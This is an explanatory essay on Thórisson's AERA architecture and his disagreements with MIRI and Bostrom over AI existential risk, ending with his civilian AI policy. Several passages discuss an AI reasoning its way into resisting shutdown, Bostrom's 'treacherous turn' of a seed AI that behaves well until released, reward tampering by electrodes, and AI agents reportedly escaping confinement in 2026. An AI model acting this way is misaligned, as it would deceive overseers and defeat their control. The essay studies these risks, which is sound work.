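Suppose a deployed AERA has thousands of models, and any of five could supply each step of a ten-step plan. After the plan had run, an engineer could read the ten models it used in a few minutes. To be sure beforehand that no such plan does any harm, the engineer would have to consider 5¹⁰ chains, nearly 10 million, while AERA kept changing its models.

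A computer could do much of this work by starting from a harmful outcome and running the models backwards, as AERA does with its goals, to find the plans that lead there. This search would find only the dangers that the models describe, so it would miss, for example, the danger of a chemical that the machine has only ever treated as a liquid to move from place to place.

Making AERA faster could also make it harder to read. Nivel and colleagues suggested that AERA could turn sequences of models it uses often into machine code, which runs faster but is more rigid. They expected this to help AERA scale up. Machine code is very hard for people to follow, so the designers would have to keep the original models alongside it and make sure the two still matched.

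People could therefore probably still read a very large AERA's decisions one at a time. That would make failures much easier to investigate than they are in a neural network, but it would not be enough to predict what the system as a whole might do.

### Deterministic rules and unpredictable behaviour

Thórisson made a stronger claim in his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser. He said that AERA, unlike neural networks, is based on "explicit deterministic logic", and that his group might have found a new way to ensure that self-expanding AI is predictable. A year earlier, he and his colleagues had called such systems "essentially non-deterministic" because their behaviour depends on experience.

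The two statements are compatible up to a point. Each inference in AERA follows an exact rule, so the same model with the same input gives the same result. But AERA's models depend on its experience. If two copies with the same seed spend a year in different factories, they may react differently to the same falling box. Timing also affects what AERA does, because it drops jobs when it is busy, and in the 2013 version the computer's operating system also affected when each job ran.

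Nivel and colleagues wanted determinism at a higher level, meaning that the machine should consistently reach its goals and respect its constraints, however it does so. Owners care about this kind of predictability, but exact rules don't guarantee it. A neural network also runs on exact arithmetic. With its weights frozen and random choices switched off, it should give the same answer to the same question next year, while AERA might not. Determinism is therefore the wrong thing to emphasise. AERA's advantage is that people can read its models, which helps them explain its behaviour afterwards and sometimes foresee it.

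Thórisson also made a better argument, based on self-knowledge. He told Muehlhauser that hand-written programs contain mistakes that appear only when a particular internal state meets a particular situation, and that there are too many combinations to test. He thought a machine with a model of itself would be more predictable because it could examine how it reaches its goals. He compared this to knowing your grandmother well enough to be fairly sure she won't rob a bank.

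However, we have known our grandmothers for decades, and we know many other people like them. Nobody has that kind of experience with AERA, and S1 didn't use the self-modelling that this argument depends on. Thórisson's complaint about hand-written software also applies to AERA's fixed core, which people wrote by hand and which includes the part that manages its motivations. He added that his group was in the middle of this research and that "much work remains to be done".

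### Education in place of proof

Some researchers would prefer a proof that a self-modifying machine is safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 2013 report, had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The proof would also have to show that all later rewrites remain beneficial, which Nivel and colleagues call "extremely hard indeed", and nobody had built a Gödel machine when they wrote.

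AERA makes small changes without proof and keeps those that work. Nivel and colleagues argue that it needs no protection against destructive rewriting, because a new model starts with low reliability and so has little influence, and AERA removes an old model only after bad results. They had to adjust the scoring to make this work, because a model that has been right 99 times out of 99 would need 99 failures in a row before its reliability fell below 0.5. AERA therefore also calculates a temporary score from a fixed number of results, which lets it react sooner when its surroundings change.

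The weakness of this method is that a bad result must happen before the machine can learn from it, which is acceptable when a robot drops a cup but not when it drops a patient. Nivel and colleagues also concede that the method could fail in surroundings that are too deceptive or hostile, because the machine would learn nothing useful from its experience.

Bas Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber developed the idea in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They point out that most research asks whether a machine can prove that a proposed self-modification is beneficial and safe, but not where the proposal comes from. They suggest a class of systems called experience-based AI, which grow in small steps under a teacher's guidance while people test their understanding. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the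 project. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), the recommended grant was $196,650, and the worry behind it was that machines might break important constraints by modifying themselves.

Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute that he distrusts proofs because a proof holds only for the surroundings that the designers described, and they cannot describe the world in full or foresee where the machine will end up. Futurism's *Avoiding Ex Machina* compares his alternative to childhood, in which people pick up values through example and trial and error. In his slides, Steunebrink (2017) asks for self-modifications that are fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. AERA's models already come close to this. He also wants many "pressure tests" over time to see whether the machine understands its constraints, especially the ethical ones.

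Such tests could draw on Thórisson's view that to understand something is to be able to predict it, achieve goals with it, explain it and recreate it. For example, if a warehouse robot must not block fire exits, a tester could ask it to predict which stacks of boxes would block one, rearrange a room so that the exit stays clear, explain what is wrong with a particular stack, and set up an example of its own. The tester would learn much more from this than from watching the robot behave well for a week.

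But a robot could understand the constraints well enough to pass all four tests and still block the exit the next day, because another goal had a higher expected value at that moment. Education would help more with what the constraints mean than with how much weight the robot gives them. No designer can write down everything that counts as harm, so a machine with a fixed drive against causing harm would have to learn most of it. Even though nobody could rewrite the drive itself, it would be only as good as what the machine had learned.

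All this is a sensible research plan, but S1 learned only by watching two people talk, and nobody tested whether it understood an ethical constraint.

### Learning where mistakes are expensive

Thórisson's publication list includes a case study that he and Jordi Bieger presented in 2018 on the requirements for trustworthy cumulative learning in air traffic control, where trial and error could kill people. A study of requirements is far from a working controller, but air traffic control is a hard test for his approach because Nivel and colleagues had limited AERA to missions that don't need rigorous determinism, and people would accept very little variation in how a machine keeps aircraft apart.

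The S1 experiments suggest one way to begin. The team let S1 take part in the conversation only after it had watched long enough to predict all the main types of event accurately. A machine could watch human controllers in the same way, for months if necessary, while engineers compared its predictions with what the controllers did and examined the models behind the wrong predictions. It would learn the routine work well, but much less about emergencies that happen once in ten years. It would probably have to practise those in a simulator, and the simulator's builders would have to think of them first.

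## Where he disagrees with the existential-risk arguments

Some researchers worry that machines could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which they call an existential risk. MIRI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for taking this risk seriously. Thórisson thinks the fear comes from a mistake about what future machines will be like.

### The exchange with Muehlhauser

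In the 2014 interview, Thórisson responded to a fear he attributed to Stephen Hawking, among others. As he described it, a superhuman AI must set its own subgoals, and nobody will have written its goals by hand, so people cannot control which subgoals it sets or be sure that it will behave safely. He called this reasoning "a reasonable induction based on incorrect premises".

Muehlhauser said he couldn't tell which premises Thórisson thought were wrong. Thórisson answered that people expect superhuman AI to share the faults he saw in hand-written software, so they imagine something like a deranged human with the bugs of a laptop. He thought a machine that knew itself would be more like the predictable grandmother in his comparison, and that people could also look inside it. He expected future superhuman software to resemble "an autonomous hammer", a tool that gives its designers an extra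 level of control. He also said that the mechanisms that help animals survive could be turned "upside-down" so that a machine would preserve its environment instead of itself, but he did not explain how.

Muehlhauser doubted that Hawking was thinking of deranged software. Hawking had links to organisations influenced by Bostrom and by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and their reasons for concern, which MIRI had summed up as five theses, don't depend on bugs. Muehlhauser asked whether Thórisson thought his points undercut those reasons as well. Thórisson replied, "Yes, absolutely," but the interview ended without further explanation.

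### How his points bear on the five theses

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) makes these claims:

- **Intelligence explosion:** a sufficiently smart AI can quickly make itself smarter, for example by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing computer time, and will become extremely intelligent before such gains run out.
- **Orthogonality:** a very intelligent AI could have almost any set of preferences, such as wanting as many paperclips as possible.
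- **Convergent instrumental goals:** most final goals call for some of the same means, such as matter and energy, so an AI with nothing against people might still take what they need to live.
- **Complexity of value:** no short description captures what people want, and an AI with randomly chosen goals would do nothing that we find worthwhile.
- **Fragility of value:** a goal system that is 90% right may deliver almost none of the value, just as dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted.

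Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives more careful versions of the second and third. His orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible in principle, and he adds that giving an AI a goal that respects people may not be easy in practice. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check again that it had made 32, if nothing else would serve its goal better.

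Thórisson did not say how his points undercut any of the theses, so the links drawn here are inferred from what he has said about AERA.

AERA is a good example of orthogonality, because its designers can write almost any drive into the seed and it will pursue that drive using the same machinery of models and subgoals. But Thórisson can also use this to answer the fear he attributed to Hawking, since people do write AERA's top-level goals by hand. Bostrom agrees that if designers can make an agent stably pursue a chosen goal, we can predict that it will do so. MIRI worried that a self-improving AI might lose its original preferences over a billion rewrites, and AERA addresses this directly by banning changes to its drives.

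His points are weaker against the argument from convergent instrumental goals. AERA could come to resist being switched off even without a drive to keep operating. Suppose a robot's only drive is to deliver parcels. If it has learned that it can't deliver parcels while switched off, reasoning backwards from that drive gives it the subgoal of staying on. A hammer has no goals to reason from, so it can't form such a subgoal. MIRI accepts that an agent can have a basic preference against any particular action, so designers could add a drive against resisting shutdown, but that drive would have to outweigh the others.

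The last two theses are about what people want, and they would hold even for a machine that was perfectly reliable and easy to read. MIRI's example is an AI told to make people happy, which turns their pleasure centres up to the maximum. An engineer who inspected its goal would find exactly what the designers had intended to write. To see why MIRI is so pessimistic, suppose that a good future depends on 50 separate things, and that designers have a 98% chance of getting each one right:

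chance of getting all 50 right = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

This assumes that the chances are independent, that any single omission ruins the result and that nobody can correct it later. Thórisson would surely reject the last assumption, since he wants people to keep teaching the machine. He did not discuss the intelligence explosion in the interview, but he did a year later.

### Raising a safe machine

In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang oppose slowing or stopping research until theorists can guarantee that AGI is safe. They argue that no mathematical guarantee is possible for a fallible system that keeps learning from a world nobody can fully predict. They think the best hope is to educate the system from the start, while it is still a relatively harmless "baby".

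They also write that nobody could predict such a system's behaviour in the middle to long term, even with its full source code. If so, looking inside the machine, as Thórisson suggested in the interview, is least useful in the middle to long term, which is the period that most worries MIRI.

Bieger and colleagues respond to the intelligence explosion argument by pointing out that a machine needs more hardware, software, knowledge or skill to grow explosively. People can withhold these by confining, monitoring and resetting the machine. They must be especially careful when it becomes able to both read and use the internet. The researchers argue that a baby AI could not manipulate the people confining it or hide its intelligence, and that nobody expects it to go from harmless to world-threatening in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene.

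They also reply to the argument from instrumental convergence. A real AI would be pursuing many goals and might never realise that people threatened its survival, or might see them as valuable partners. An all-knowing AI might recognise the threat at once. Rebellion would also be risky, because it could fail and the machine could not rule out that a stronger AI was waiting. Teachers could emphasise peaceful methods and the value of relationships, and need not train the system in warfare.

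This advice is reasonable for a weak system, but good behaviour may not last once the system is strong. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers test a seed AI in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this change a "treacherous turn". While people can still switch an AI off, it has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. If a well-raised machine and a scheming one would both pass every test, passing doesn't tell us which we have.

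AERA offers a better defence against this than a neural network does. To bide its time, AERA would need a plan, and engineers could read the models that made up the plan. But Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no deception beforehand. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. S1's goal of hearing "thank you" could go wrong in the same way. Until the AI learned about electrodes, an engineer could read all its models and correctly report that it was planning no harm.

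The risk of failure would also deter a machine less as it grew stronger. The possibility of other powerful AIs is a better argument, and Bostrom concedes that it complicates his thesis in ways nobody fully understands.

Confinement has since proved difficult in practice. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These agents were not the carefully educated systems that Bieger and colleagues had in mind, but a leading company failed to keep them off the internet, one of the precautions the 2015 paper relies on.

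In 2015, Thórisson told Iceland Review that a takeover by autonomous robots was too hypothetical to be anything but science fiction. He added that it would require truly self-programming systems, which his own university was developing, though the work was at a very early stage. He thus considered the danger remote but had not shown that it was impossible.

### Researchers who expect less control

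In 2020, Thórisson and seven others, including Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, published a much less reassuring view in *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a Type II system as one that can work out what could happen, what could have happened and why, including what it could have done itself. It classes every other system, including all present-day AI, as Type I.

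By their definition, a Type I system cannot betray anyone, although a badly designed one might appear to. They treat instrumental convergence as a design mistake and, unlike Thórisson in Iceland Review, accept that Type I systems can lead to existential risks. A Type II system could betray people on purpose, and they expect it to be unpredictable and uncontrollable, but it might understand people well enough for each side to adapt to the other's values. A Type I system would be easier to control but could not understand human morality well enough. They call this trade-off the "AI safety paradox".

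They do not say which type AERA is. It already simulates the consequences of its actions before committing to them, and the project's researchers criticise neural networks for being unable to reason about what would have happened otherwise. If AERA became as capable as Thórisson hopes, it would probably be Type II. Thórisson is one of eight authors and may not endorse every sentence, but an uncontrollable system that might share our values is very different from an autonomous hammer.

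In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, also doubts that people can build a general intelligence and fully control it. Minai agrees with Thórisson that a general intelligence must cope with novelty and keep learning throughout its life, but argues that even a robot waiter would need autonomy, imagination and motivation of its own, which would also enable it to deceive and disobey. Minai therefore recommends aiming for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is about what we expect from well-behaved people and trained animals.

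Minai warns that an agent might lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour, either by choice or through gradual dilution. AERA's fixed drives are meant to prevent the deliberate loss but not the gradual one, because the machine keeps learning what the drives mean in practice.

"Almost always" may also be too low a standard. If a million robots each made 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in a million was unacceptable, they would make 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day. That could be tolerable if the robots only spilled soup, but not if even one decision caused an irreversible catastrophe.

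### Where MIRI and Thórisson agree

*The Problem* (2024, last revised in December 2025) sets out MIRI's current position. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. One of their main reasons is close to Thórisson's own complaint, that developers "grow" neural networks instead of designing them and cannot explain why a network makes a given choice. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also share his comparison with alchemy. A chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is called "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and according to the book's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter is about how AI labs try to align superintelligence with human aims.

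Thórisson concludes that neural network developers will never create general intelligence. MIRI thinks they will create something extremely powerful and lose control of it. What neural networks achieved in 2026 fits MIRI's expectation better, but greater ability does not by itself make extinction 90% likely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that MIRI is overconfident. Thórisson could take that position too, which would be much easier to defend than calling the danger science fiction.

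He could also point out that the book's central claim doesn't cover AERA, because the claim, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is about superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI expects that people could in principle build AI without the defects of today's systems, but sees this as a long-term hope.

AERA might even help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a chosen goal into a machine. MIRI considers this more fundamental than outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal. MIRI thinks inner alignment is far beyond current methods, because training shapes what a network does without reliably determining which goals it pursues. AERA's designers write its goals in directly. If the system could scale up, which nobody has shown, Thórisson would have a serious answer on inner alignment. He would still need one on outer alignment, because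 the designers might write in the wrong goal.

### War, surveillance and concentrated power

MIRI wrote in 2013 that it was less worried about bad people creating AI than about nobody knowing how to give a self-modifying AI stable preferences. Thórisson worries much more about who has AI and what they use it for. In the interview, he compared the dangers of current and near-future AI to those of firearms, explosives and computer viruses. He considered them smaller than the dangers of nuclear power or genetic engineering, but said this could change radically in the coming decades.

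He wrote the CADIA Clause, named after his laboratory, which any programmer can add to a software licence. It forbids using the software to invade privacy, violate human rights, cause bodily or emotional distress, or commit or prepare for an act of war. His group released its own software under it. Such a licence makes the author's position clear, but it probably won't stop an army willing to ignore it.

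In August 2015, Thórisson's institute, IIIM, announced a policy against developing military technology, which it described as the first of its kind. Thórisson said that researchers should help to prevent abuse of the knowledge they produce. IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, updated in April 2025, rules out military funding and any project intended to cause injury, violate privacy or human rights, break the law or prepare for war. The institute's two main reasons are that military research can feed an arms race and that governments increasingly use advanced technology to spy on law-abiding citizens.

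The policy also bars IIIM from collaborating with a civilian institution if military funds paid for 15% or more of that institution's projects over the past five years. The threshold is based on the number of projects, not their funding, so a large weapons contract counts the same as a small study.

Thórisson's essay on the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI explains why he fears military AI even though he thinks little of the technology. He expects such a project to draw other countries into a race and make multinational companies even more powerful. He argues that the unreliability of its products would matter less in weapons than in hospitals or bridges, because destruction "feeds on chaos" and warmongers can tolerate some mistaken killings. These warnings don't depend on who is right about superintelligence, because none of the harms he describes requires a machine smarter than people.

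By May 2026, Thórisson was warning, in his announcement of IIIM's report, that contemporary AI threatens democracy, freedom and the national sovereignty of the Nordic countries. The report recommends that the Nordic and Baltic countries look for transparent AI that needs much less data as an alternative to the American technology giants' products. A country that depends on foreign companies for systems it cannot inspect does give up some control. But transparency would solve only part of the problem, since a government can spy on its citizens with software it fully understands.

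### Regulating uses or banning research

Thórisson told Muehlhauser that governments should regulate what people do with knowledge and leave scientists free to choose their questions, as long as they observe safety measures. He argued that a ban on a line of research works only if every country enforces it, and that people are bad at predicting which research will prove useful. He preferred the way governments handle explosives and uranium, with permits, inspections and law enforcement. He also wanted scientists to publish the results of publicly funded work so that no small group could keep them to itself.

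Bills to prohibit superintelligent AI have since appeared in the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, agrees with Thórisson that a ban in only a few countries would fail, but sees this as a reason for an international effort.

The two sides disagree less about methods than about when the danger begins. MIRI's proposed "off switch" for advanced AI would involve tracking the hardware and restricting the work to a limited number of monitored sites, much as governments license places that handle uranium. Thórisson's distinction between research and application works if a machine is harmless until someone puts it to use. If a machine could escape or deceive its developers during an experiment, the experiment itself would be dangerous, and regulating only the finished product would be too late.

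His preferred kind of AI would also be harder to police. Inspectors can look for the huge data centres that train today's leading models, but they would have much more trouble finding a self-programming system that started from a small seed and learned from little data on ordinary computers.
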